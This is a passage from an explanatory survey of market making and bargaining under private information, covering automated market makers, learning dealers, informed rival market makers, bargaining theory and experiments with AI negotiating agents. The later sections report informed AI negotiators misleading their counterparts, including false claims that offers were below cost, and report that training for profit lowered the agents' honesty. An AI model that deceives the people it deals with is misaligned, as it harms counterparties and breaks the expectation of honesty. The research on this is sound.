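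Clients who trade on speed, by contrast, buy or sell only when a quote is out of date, often for a gain of a few basis points. By then the dealer has little to learn from them. Under the model, the dealer should quote them defensive prices even on trades that would reduce its position.

The simulations used the same model that produced the strategy, so they don't show how well the strategy would work in a real market. The formulas are also approximations that work best when price reading and informed trading have small effects. The dealer has to supply its own estimates of how prices move after trades with each group, so all the difficulties with markouts apply here too. On an exchange where everyone sees the same quotes, an agent has to use the same skew for price readers and ordinary customers.

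## How automated market makers cope with informed traders and rivals

A dealer that suspects a customer is better informed can widen its spread, skew its quotes or stop trading. The simplest automated market makers can do none of these. On cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap, liquidity providers deposit two assets in a pool and share the trading fees. A fixed formula sets the price at which anyone can swap one asset for the other.

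### A pool with a fixed formula

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000. Its formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and the price for a very small trade is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $1. Then the token's price jumps to $1.40 on a large outside exchange. The pool's price doesn't change until someone trades with it, so an arbitrageur, who profits from price differences between markets, buys tokens from the pool until its price is also $1.40. Ignoring fees, the arbitrageur pays $183 for 155 tokens and sells them outside for $217, a gain of $34.

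The providers may not notice the loss, because their pool has risen in value from $2,000 to $2,366. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring it by comparing the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at the outside price. That portfolio would be worth $2,400, so the pool's loss-versus-rebalancing is $34, the same as the arbitrageur's gain.

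If the token then falls back to $1, an arbitrageur sells the pool 155 tokens for $183 when they are worth only $155 elsewhere. The pool again holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, which is why people in the industry often call such losses "impermanent." But a trader who had sold 155 tokens at $1.40 and bought them back at $1 would have made $62, while the pool made the same trades at worse prices and gained nothing.

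The loss is easy to calculate for small price changes. If the price rises by a fraction *r*, a pool worth *V* sells tokens worth about *rV*/4, at an average price that is too low by *r*/2. It therefore loses *r*²*V*/8. A fall costs the same amount, so the losses add up instead of cancelling. Over any period:

loss as a share of the pool = (volatility)² / 8

At 5% daily volatility, the pool loses 0.05²/8 of its value each day, or about 0.03%. That is $313 a day on a $1 million pool, and about 11% over a year. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss.

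Some newer pools let providers offer their money only within a chosen price range. By the paper's formulas, a provider who covers prices from 19% below the current one to 21% above it needs about a tenth of the money to support the same amount of trading. While the price stays in that range, the provider still loses the same number of dollars to arbitrageurs, so it loses about ten times as much per dollar invested and needs correspondingly higher fees per dollar to make up for it.

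This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the informed share, because the arbitrageurs only need to know the current price on another exchange. Losses to people who know where the price will go next are much harder to calculate.

Milionis and colleagues applied the measure to a Uniswap pool that traded ether for a digital dollar from August 2021 to July 2022. Fees exceeded the calculated losses by about 8% of the pool's value a year, so a market maker that takes no precautions can still profit if enough uninformed traders pay its fees. But the providers' total return was about −6% a year, because ether's price fell. Those price changes accounted for 99.991% of the variance in returns, so an agent that watched only its total profit could hardly tell whether its fees were covering its losses to arbitrageurs.

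### Programs that learn their quotes

Other programs learn which quotes are profitable by trying them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested whether two such programs competing to sell a share would arrive at the break-even price in Glosten and Milgrom's theory.

In the main simulation, the share is equally likely to be worth $4 or nothing. For private reasons, a client's valuation differs from the share's true worth by a random amount, with a standard deviation of $5. She buys from the cheaper dealer if the price is below her valuation, and the dealers split the sale if they charge the same. The break-even price is $2.68. At that price, clients buy about 60% of the time if the share is worth $4 and 30% if it is worth nothing, so the shares the dealers sell are worth $2.68 on average.

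The programs start without any of this information and learn by a method called Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate of the profit from each of 139 possible prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. After each client, it updates the estimate for the price it charged, moving it 1% of the way toward the profit it just made.

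Colliard and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times, with a million clients in each run. The programs learned to cover their losses to informed clients but not to compete fully. The final price averaged $4.97 and was above $2.68 in every run.

The two market makers stopped undercutting each other because the benefit was hard to detect. If both charge $5, each earns an average of 30 cents per client. If one cut its price to $4.90, it would take all the sales and earn an average of 59 cents. But it would earn nothing, 90 cents or $4.90 from any one client, depending on whether she buys and what the share turns out to be worth. Each price gets about 90 random trials, after which the average profit at $4.90 would still have a margin of error of about 28 cents, almost as large as the 29-cent gain.

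The rival's price also keeps changing, which makes the estimates less reliable. When the researchers fixed one dealer's price at $5, the other learned to charge $4.90 after about 46,000 clients. Collusion can't explain the high prices, because the programs had no record of past prices and so couldn't punish a rival for undercutting. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the research, estimates that such programs might need billions of trades to become more competitive.

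Adverse selection reduced the dealers' profit per sale. When clients are more likely to buy valuable shares, a dealer makes the large $4.90 profit less often. Its results then vary less from client to client, so it can more easily learn that undercutting is profitable.

The programs also adjusted to higher risk but not to lower risk. They raised their prices within a few hundred clients when the researchers widened the range of possible share values from $4 to $7, which makes adverse selection more costly, but kept their prices the same when the range was narrowed to $1. Lower profits reduce a program's estimate of what its current price will earn until another price looks better, while higher profits raise that estimate, so the program keeps its price. An agent that learns this way needs to resume testing lower prices when its costs fall.

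The programs had similar trouble revising their prices in response to a client's decision. In a version where two clients arrived before the share's value became known, the programs raised their prices too much if the first client bought and lowered them too little if she didn't.

In theory, two competing dealers are enough to bring the price down to break-even, but in these simulations prices fell gradually as the number of dealers rose from two to ten, so a customer's agent would benefit from asking more dealers for quotes. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers trained with neural networks, rather than the simpler Q-learning, also settled on spreads above the competitive level.

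### What theory predicts about an informed rival

A market maker may also face a better-informed market maker. Lovo (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Auctions* that competing risk-neutral dealers charge no spread when nobody is better informed than anyone else.

Calcagno and Lovo (2006), in *Bid-Ask Price Competition with Asymmetric Information between Market-Makers*, studied what happens when one dealer learns what an asset is worth and the others don't. For example, a contract might be equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. An uninformed dealer asks $50, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If the contract will pay, the informed dealer asks more than $50, and the uninformed dealer sells a $100 contract for $50. If it won't pay, the informed dealer asks less than $50 and makes the sale. So the uninformed dealer sells only when it loses $50.

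Uninformed dealers face the winner's curse here too, so they quote more cautiously even though no customer has private information. They also tend to follow the informed dealer's public quotes, because they can learn from them. The informed dealer can exploit this by posting misleading quotes. It makes a profit on average, while the others break even.

This suggests that dealers should widen their spreads as a rival becomes better informed. But Calcagno and Lovo's informed dealer always knows the value exactly, so their model doesn't show what happens as that dealer's information gradually improves.

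### Testing the prediction

Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, of ETH Zürich, tested this in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (November 2026). They simulated a market in which one market maker gets a private signal and its rivals get none, and varied the signal's accuracy from 55% to 100%.

The signal is about whether the market is under buying or selling pressure. Either kind of pressure has an 80% chance of continuing from one step to the next. Under buying pressure, about 2.5 buy orders and 0.9 sell orders arrive per step and the price rises by 0.78 on average, so a market maker tends to lose money when it sells. Under selling pressure, it tends to lose money when it buys.

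Everyone can see all the quotes. Each order goes to one quote at random, with better prices more likely to get it. Some orders go to a background quote, which represents other traders who follow simple rules. A market maker earns the difference between its quote and the market price on each trade, and gains or loses on its inventory as the price moves. Holding a large position also incurs a penalty. Each market maker trains its own neural network through repeated play, without sharing information with the others.

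A program might fail to respond to a rival simply because it learns badly, so the researchers first tested their method on a market with a single market maker, where they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly by working backward from the last step. A perfectly informed market maker would earn 161.54 per session of 200 steps and an uninformed one 117.91, so perfect information adds 43.63, or 37%. The learning program earned 94% to 96% of the maximum and captured 88% to 94% of the value of the information.

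The table shows the main results with one informed and two uninformed market makers. The researchers trained each case ten times from different random starting points.

| Signal is right | Informed maker's spread | Rivals' average spread | Informed maker's profit | Rivals' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.56 | 2.62 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 2.62 | 51.6 | 45.5 |
| 85% | 2.45 | 2.61 | 66.0 | 45.9 |
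| 100% | 2.29 | 2.59 | 94.5 | 39.3 |

The informed market maker narrowed its spread by about a tenth and doubled its profit, while its rivals' spreads hardly changed. Failing to detect a change doesn't show that it is negligible, so before looking at the results the researchers decided to count a change as negligible if it was less than half the smallest step by which a market maker could change its quote. The rivals' response was reliably within that margin.

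The researchers then tried two and four market makers, larger trades, and different amounts of background trading. The rivals' spread did not widen significantly in any version. When the background quote had only a quarter of its usual weight, the rivals narrowed their spread by 0.11, apparently to keep up with the informed market maker. With two market makers, the spread appeared to change little, but there were too few training runs to rule out a larger change.

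### How the rivals responded instead

When the informed rival moved its quotes in a way that suggested buying pressure, the uninformed market makers skewed theirs in the same direction, to buy more and sell less. The correlation between their skew and the hidden pressure grew from 0.05 to 0.24 as the rival's signal improved, and they could have learned about the pressure only from the rival's quotes.

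Oberle and colleagues measured the value of using hints in rivals' quotes when the signal was always right. They replaced one uninformed market maker with a simple rule that always quoted the same spread, which earned 24.2 less. A version that widened its spread when rivals' quotes gave a strong hint earned 18.2 less. A version that instead skewed its quotes in the direction of the hint earned only 4.5 less.

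Widening the spread still helps an agent that can't do anything else. The best constant spread widened as the rival's signal improved, because a market maker with a constant spread can't skew its quotes or use them to reduce its inventory.

### Why an informed rival differs from an informed customer

An informed customer trades against the market maker's quotes. If more customers are informed, more of the orders that reach the market are harmful, and someone has to bear the cost. An informed rival avoids harmful orders but doesn't change how many there are, because it doesn't trade against anyone's quotes.

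In the main version, most of the orders that the informed market maker avoided went to the background quote rather than to its strategic rivals. Exposure here means how many more units a market maker sold per step under buying pressure than under selling pressure. As the signal improved, the informed market maker's exposure fell from 0.217 to 0.005, while its rivals' rose only from 0.215 to 0.222.

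That might have happened only because the background quote kept accepting harmful orders at a fixed price, so the researchers let that quote widen after losses. The rivals' exposure then rose from 0.315 to 0.346, which by itself would justify a wider spread, but the rivals still didn't widen theirs. The researchers attribute this to the informed rival also offering better prices, so that a wider quote would have lost the others more business than it saved in losses. This fits the results, though the simulation doesn't completely separate the two effects.

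Even so, competition from the background quote affected the uninformed market makers' profit more than the accuracy of the rival's signal did. Their profit ranged from about 25 to 86 depending on the strength of that competition, but fell by only about 6 as the signal's accuracy rose from 55% to 100%.

### How far the result extends

The simulation's most important limit is that it has no informed customers. Orders also arrive at the same rate however wide the quotes are. In a real market, an informed rival and informed customers may appear together, for example just before a company announces its earnings. The informed customers would then give a market maker the usual reason to widen its spread, and the study doesn't show how this would combine with the effect of the informed rival.

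The result also doesn't refute Calcagno and Lovo, whose model differs in several ways. In their model, the best quote always wins, so a dealer learns more from making a sale. Oberle and colleagues tested this difference by sending every order to the best price first, and the rivals' spread still didn't widen, but they didn't remove the other differences. Calcagno and Lovo's informed dealer keeps its information until a public announcement, which gives it time to mislead the others, while the informed dealer in the simulation gets a new signal at every step. Calcagno and Lovo also have no background quote to absorb the orders that dealers turn away, and their dealers don't worry about inventory.

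The market makers also didn't learn the best available strategies. The researchers trained one market maker without letting it see its rivals' quotes, then put it in an uninformed market maker's place and trained it further. It earned 12 to 25 more per session than the one it replaced, mostly by keeping a smaller inventory. Its spread didn't respond to the rival's information either. An agent that copies its rivals' quotes should therefore check whether the extra inventory risk is worth it.

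The informed market maker made a similar mistake when its signal was weak, because it had learned to react too strongly to it. In a version that assigned the informed role at random, a market maker whose signal was right 55% of the time earned about 5 more per session when the researchers switched the signal off. Switching off an agent's information source in a simulation is an easy way to check whether the agent uses it well.

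### When more informed trading goes with higher profits

In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) instead varied how informed customers were, by changing the share of order flow that responded to the gap between an item's underlying value and its market price. Their simulated market makers, also trained by repeated play, competed with one another as the underlying value drifted over time.

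When volatility was low, an aggressive market maker lost 0.73 on average if 1% of the order flow was informed, but gained 1.68 at 5% and 4.36 at 50%. Above 50% there was no clear trend, and it gained 3.93 when all the order flow was informed. Profits also tended to rise with the informed share for the other types of market maker and at higher volatility.

In one session with few informed traders, the price stayed above the underlying value for about the first half. When it fell back, all the market makers lost money. The aggressive ones built up the largest positions during the fall and later had to unwind them at worse prices. In a similar session where 95% of traders were informed, their orders corrected the price before it moved far from the value. The market makers held smaller positions and made steady gains.

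This does not contradict Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which more informed trading requires a wider spread and can close the market, because the two models define "informed" differently. Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders buy or sell only when they expect to profit at the market maker's expense. In the simulation, informed orders become more frequent on the profitable side when the price is wrong, but arrive at the same rate as uninformed ones when it is right. A fully informed market therefore still has many orders that do the market makers no harm.

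The two models also hold different things constant. Glosten and Milgrom's spread covers the expected loss at a given level of uncertainty about the value. In the simulation, more orders from informed traders also cost the market makers more for any given gap between price and value, but those orders close the gap, so later trades cost less. Competition keeps the expected profit of Glosten and Milgrom's market maker at zero, so it would make no extra profit from this, whereas the simulated market makers could keep the gain.

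The simulation also includes inventory risk, which Glosten and Milgrom leave out. Much of the benefit came from smaller inventories and fewer sudden reversals, which a market-making agent would miss if it counted only its losses to informed customers. The simulation's worst results came in the market with the fewest informed traders, where the price could move far from the underlying value before anyone corrected it.

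## Bargaining when each side's limit is private

Market makers and bidders lose money when a counterparty knows more about an item's common value. When only private values are hidden, a counterparty's acceptance no longer suggests that the other side misjudged the item's common value. A seller then risks asking too little, or losing the sale by asking too much.

### A single offer

Suppose an item costs the seller nothing, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The seller names one price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. The buyer accepts a price of *p* with probability (100 − *p*)/100, so the seller expects to earn *p*(100 − *p*)/100. This is zero at $0 and $100 and highest at $50. The buyer accepts that price half the time, so the seller earns $25 on average.

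Selling to every buyer would create an average surplus of $50. The half of buyers who accept a price of $50 value the item at $75 on average, so they gain an average of $25 each, or $12.50 per offer made. The half who refuse value it at $25 on average, so missed trades cost another $12.50 per offer.

A seller who knew the buyer's limit would ask for a penny less. He would sell every time and earn almost $50 on average, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. Half of his extra $25 would come from the buyer's information rent and half from sales he would otherwise have missed.

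If the item costs the seller something, his best price is halfway between his cost and $100. If his cost is $40, he should ask $70, which loses half of the sales that would have created a surplus.

### Several offers

A seller who can make more than one offer may do better by starting high. If he asks $75, then $50, then $25, and each buyer accepts the first price below her limit, he earns $37.50 on average. But a buyer who expects the cuts will wait. If her limit is $80, she gains $5 by accepting $75 and $55 by waiting for $25. If every buyer waits for $25, the seller earns only $18.75 on average, less than he would earn from a single price of $50.

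The evidence from AI agents favours high openings with gradual concessions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five leading models bargained with one another 15,000 times. The model that got the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach a deal. As a buyer, a model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. With only five models, other differences between them could explain some of these results.

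Patience also helps human buyers. Bergemann and colleagues cite research by Backus and colleagues on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less. But delay can destroy value, as it did in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, which averaged about three rounds compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

### When both limits are private

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game with two private limits in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The game then has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which both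 strategies are linear:

buyer's bid = (2/3) × value + 8.33

seller's ask = (2/3) × cost + 25

The buyer's formula is her best response to the seller's asks, which are spread evenly from $25 to $91.67. If a buyer with value *v* bids *b*, she trades with sellers who ask between $25 and *b*, and pays (3*b* + 25)/4 on average. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to (*b* − 25) × [*v* − (3*b* + 25)/4]. This is zero at *b* = 25 and at *b* = (4*v* − 25)/3, and it is highest halfway between, which gives the formula above. The seller's calculation is symmetric.

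A buyer whose value is $80 should bid $61.67, which gains her $15.13 on average. If she bid her true value, she would trade more often but pay more each time, and her average gain would fall to $11.34.

When both sides shade their prices, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $50, the seller asks $58.33 and they trade at $60. If the buyer's value is instead $70, she bids $55 and they miss a trade worth $20. They miss 44% of the trades that would create a surplus. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still realise an average of $14.06 out of a possible $16.67, or 84%.

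The game has other equilibria. In one, both sides insist on a price of $50 and trade only if that price suits them both, which yields an average surplus of $12.50.

### Why some good trades must be lost

Better rules can't recover all the missed trades. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their theorem applies when the two limits are independent and private, and their possible ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure that a profitable trade exists. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

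- The two sides trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.
- Each side is willing to take part, given what it knows.
- Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its limit.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem covers any number of rounds and any exchange of messages, so it applies to the most skilful agents as well.

Buyer and seller would have no reason to lie about their limits if the buyer paid the cost the seller stated and the seller received the value the buyer stated. Each side's statement would then affect only whether they traded, not its own price. But if the buyer's value were $80 and the seller's cost were $50, the buyer would pay $50 and the seller would receive $80. Someone else would have to put in the other $30, which is the entire surplus from the trade. Without that money, the two sides must settle on a single price, and each has a reason to misstate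 its limit in its own favor.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when both limits are spread evenly over the same range, no procedure beats the linear equilibrium on average. So even two perfect bargainers with limits spread evenly between $0 and $100 would lose an average of 16% of the possible surplus.

The problem disappears if the range of sellers' costs doesn't overlap the range of buyers' values. For example, if every seller's cost is below $50 and every buyer's value is above $50, a fixed price of $50 completes every trade.

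### The side that knew less got more

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether AI agents profit from knowing the other side's limit. The agents bargained over groceries and household goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The seller's limit for the rice was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. Bargaining lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, and gained nothing if it never did.

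Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself under four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range that limit came from. Each model played 80 trials in each condition, for 1,600 in all.

Between 97.5% and 100% of trials ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the two ranges never overlapped. The table shows how the agents divided the surplus, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

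| Model | Both know: buyer's share | Only seller knows: buyer's share | Only buyer knows: seller's share | Neither knows: buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% | 40% |

In every model, the agent that didn't know the other's limit got well over half the surplus. Theories of bargaining with one informed side predict the reverse, though they assume somewhat different rules.

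### How ignorance helped

The uninformed agents opened with more extreme offers. They typically started about a fifth of the way into the other side's possible range, from the end that favored them. About two thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true limit, and 71% of uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's. When both sides knew both limits, only 5% to 7% of opening offers were beyond the other side's limit.

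Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so the surplus is 90 cents. The table applies the average offers across all five models to this example.

| | Buyer opens | Seller opens | Buyer's last offer | Seller's last offer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits | $1.76 | $2.44 | $2.08 | $2.06 | 48 cents |
| Only the seller knows | $1.39 | $2.39 | $1.97 | $1.94 | 59 cents |

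The uninformed buyer conceded more in total, but it opened so low that it still finished ahead. The informed seller knew that a profitable deal existed and settled for a smaller share of the profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say the buyer's ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, and they compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

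When GPT-5.2 agents exchanged only prices, with no conversation, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's did not change significantly.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured the uninformed side. Its prompt gave it a range, and the favourable end of that range was an obvious place to start. The prompt also didn't mention that the other side knew its limit, and an agent that knew this might have opened more cautiously. Each model played only against itself, so the results don't show how a soft bargainer would fare against a tough one.

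### Honesty, credulity and training for profit

The informed agents tried to mislead. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, scored each agent's honesty about its own limit on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant complete openness, even against the agent's own interest. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score. The judge rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting.

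A second judge, GLM 5.2, also found the informed agents misleading and ranked Claude Opus 4.7 last, but it counted more statements as outright lies and rated several uninformed buyers as slightly sceptical. The finding about honesty is therefore better supported than the one about credulity. The result on who gained comes from the prices, so it does not depend on either finding.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its share of the surplus against an untrained copy of itself. They used two training methods and gave no reward for deception. Each trained agent knew both limits, while its opponent knew only its own.

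The trained buyers moved the average price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35. The trained sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the method, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. Deal rates also fell for both kinds of trained seller, by 13 and 28 percentage points.

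The researchers trained the models on goods costing less than $10, but prices shifted in the same directions for goods costing up to $10,000. When one model learned both roles by playing itself, the trained pair completed fewer deals and lost part of the total surplus.

The trained agents relied on messages to different degrees. The buyer trained with one method lost nearly all of its price advantage when it couldn't send messages, so a seller that looked only at offers would have been largely safe from it. With the other method, removing messages made no difference. The more aggressive seller kept its high prices without messages, but its deal rate against uninformed buyers fell from 76% to 30%.

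### Other tests of whether agents use what they know

Knowing what the other side wants also did not help in a more complicated negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each agent's outcome from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. When only the buyer had it, the scores hardly changed.

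The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the lists. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. But sellers mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer. When they gave up their preferred car model or interior, they got almost nothing extra in the price. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return didn't help, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

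*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports some exploitation by a better-informed supplier. The supplier and a purchaser bargained for up to ten rounds, and the supplier named a price first in each round. When the supplier knew the most the purchaser would pay, its share of the surplus reached 56% with one pair of limits and 68% with another. When it knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, negotiations with one pair of limits almost never ended in a deal. Each condition had only three runs, so these figures could easily change in a larger test.

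*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can use a known limit. It tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The buyers and sellers had limits between $20 and $100 and took turns sending two, four or six messages in total. With two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses, as in the take-it-or-leave-it game.

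When both sides knew both limits, whichever side made the single offer benefited. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 69% of the surplus in completed deals. Knowing both limits raised that share to 97%. When the buyer made the offer, the same information reduced the seller's share from 27% to 0.4%.

One-sided information had a similar effect. In two-message negotiations where the seller moved first, all ten models earned more as sellers when they alone knew both limits than when each side knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer moved first, nine of the ten did no better or did worse as the informed seller.

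Longer negotiations usually led to more equal splits. On a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0, GPT-6 Sol's deals with full information averaged 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Its deals with full information and six messages scored only 0.17, about as lopsided as a 96–4 split, although full information raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100% at that length.

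In all four experiments, agents often failed to take as much as their information would allow. The results differ most on whether the informed side gained at all, and the rules of the negotiation probably explain much of that difference. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had both sides make simultaneous offers over several rounds, so neither could present the other with a final price, whereas Erdogan and colleagues' two-message game let one side do so. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 exploited its position in that game, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 failed to do so in the grocery negotiations. Cosentino and colleagues also gave their agents a list of priorities instead of a limit, and using priorities to get a better deal takes more planning than naming a price just inside a known limit.

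### What an agent should reveal

An agent can't assume that its counterparty will be lenient. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), AI agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales on a person's behalf against a program with fixed rules. If an agent stated its limit, the program offered exactly that and wouldn't improve the offer. A carefully written rule-based agent captured 70% of the best achievable gain on average, but adding one sentence that stated its limit cut this to zero. The program's rules guarantee that result, so it shows how much a ruthless counterparty could take. Liu notes that current AI counterparties are usually less ruthless.

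The 17 open-weight models in the study stated their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one did so more often than they accepted a deal worse than that limit. After an internet provider offered a $140 credit, one agent asked for $165 but said its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the deal closed at $145.

An agent should therefore keep its exact limit out of its messages, as *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, instructs its buyer to do. It should also avoid revealing a deadline or a lack of alternatives, because Liu's program gave up no more than half of the available surplus when an agent revealed either. An agent that never states its limit can still reveal it through its concessions, as in the laptop example. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) also lists response times and the number of rounds among the clues.

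An agent can keep its limit private without lying about it, and a lie can lose both sides a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of $26.60. The buyer offered $23.30, then $25, then $26, and each time the seller claimed that the offer was below its cost. The buyer's private notes show that it took the claim about $25 seriously. The seller refused the last offer, which would have earned it $3.60, and neither side gained anything. Refusing a profitable final offer is a mistake, even though Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, scaled to this range of limits, also has no trade between a buyer and seller whose limits are less than $20 apart.

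More openness is worth considering when the possible surplus is small. As the surplus grows, the main danger shifts from losing the deal to losing most of the gain. Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models and compared giving them full information with telling them only that a deal was possible. When the limits were no more than $15 apart, full information improved the average score for all six pairs, with failed negotiations counted as zero. When the limits were more than $35 apart, it lowered the average score for all three pairs that included GPT-5.1.

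An agent can act on this without stating its limit. It should concede slowly while the gap might still be wide. If the negotiation is about to fail, it can make a final offer just inside its limit, as the GPT-5.1 buyer did at $26, because it gains nothing without a deal. It should avoid making that offer early, since a counterparty with time left can treat it as a new starting point. It also needs more care with a supplier it will meet again, who may remember the price.

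### Ignorance against a trained counterparty

The uninformed side did well in the grocery negotiations because the informed side didn't exploit its advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained sellers did exploit theirs, and being uninformed didn't protect their opponents. Checking each deal against the buyer's reservation price would have prevented only the outright losses.

This test involved one small model trained against a weak opponent, and the model hadn't benefited from ignorance even before training. Training for profit can also produce a less demanding bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained versions of Qwen3 to imitate example negotiations. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then rewarded the models for their results against a leading model, after which they closed more deals but lost some of the added surplus.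 The researchers blame a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

An agent that learns the other side's limit can still bargain as hard as it would have without knowing it. In the rice example, a buyer who knows that the seller's limit is $1.65 can still open at $1.39, and can use the limit to judge when to stop conceding. One way to keep the agent from softening its opening offer is to fix that offer before telling the agent the limit. The seller may take a low opening less seriously if he knows that the buyer has seen his limit, so the buyer's agent has reason not to reveal what it knows.

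## Negotiating against a more capable agent

In the grocery negotiations, agents that knew the other side's limit still got the smaller share. An agent with no extra information can also get the better price by bargaining better, and the principal on the other side may never find out. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in its San Francisco office to test whether stronger models would have an advantage. It published the results in April 2026 as *Project Deal*.

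### The same goods, sold by two models

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting the employees.

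Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know about the difference. Afterwards they exchanged the actual goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

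The most direct comparison covers 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average for the same item. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

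These effects are better compared with the mean price of $20.05 than with the median of $12, because expensive items raise an average price difference much more than they raise a median. Opus gained sellers about 13% of the mean price and saved buyers about 12%. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person, in markets where participants averaged fewer than six. Someone with three sales and three purchases would have been about $15 worse off with Haiku, not counting the deals that Haiku missed.

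The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, which probably softened the bargaining. One had asked his agent not to seem like "a haggler." Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets but couldn't do the same with the deals, so some of Opus's price advantage may have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling. The experiment also compared only two models, both made by Anthropic.

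### Why nobody noticed

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four and asked them to rate the deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

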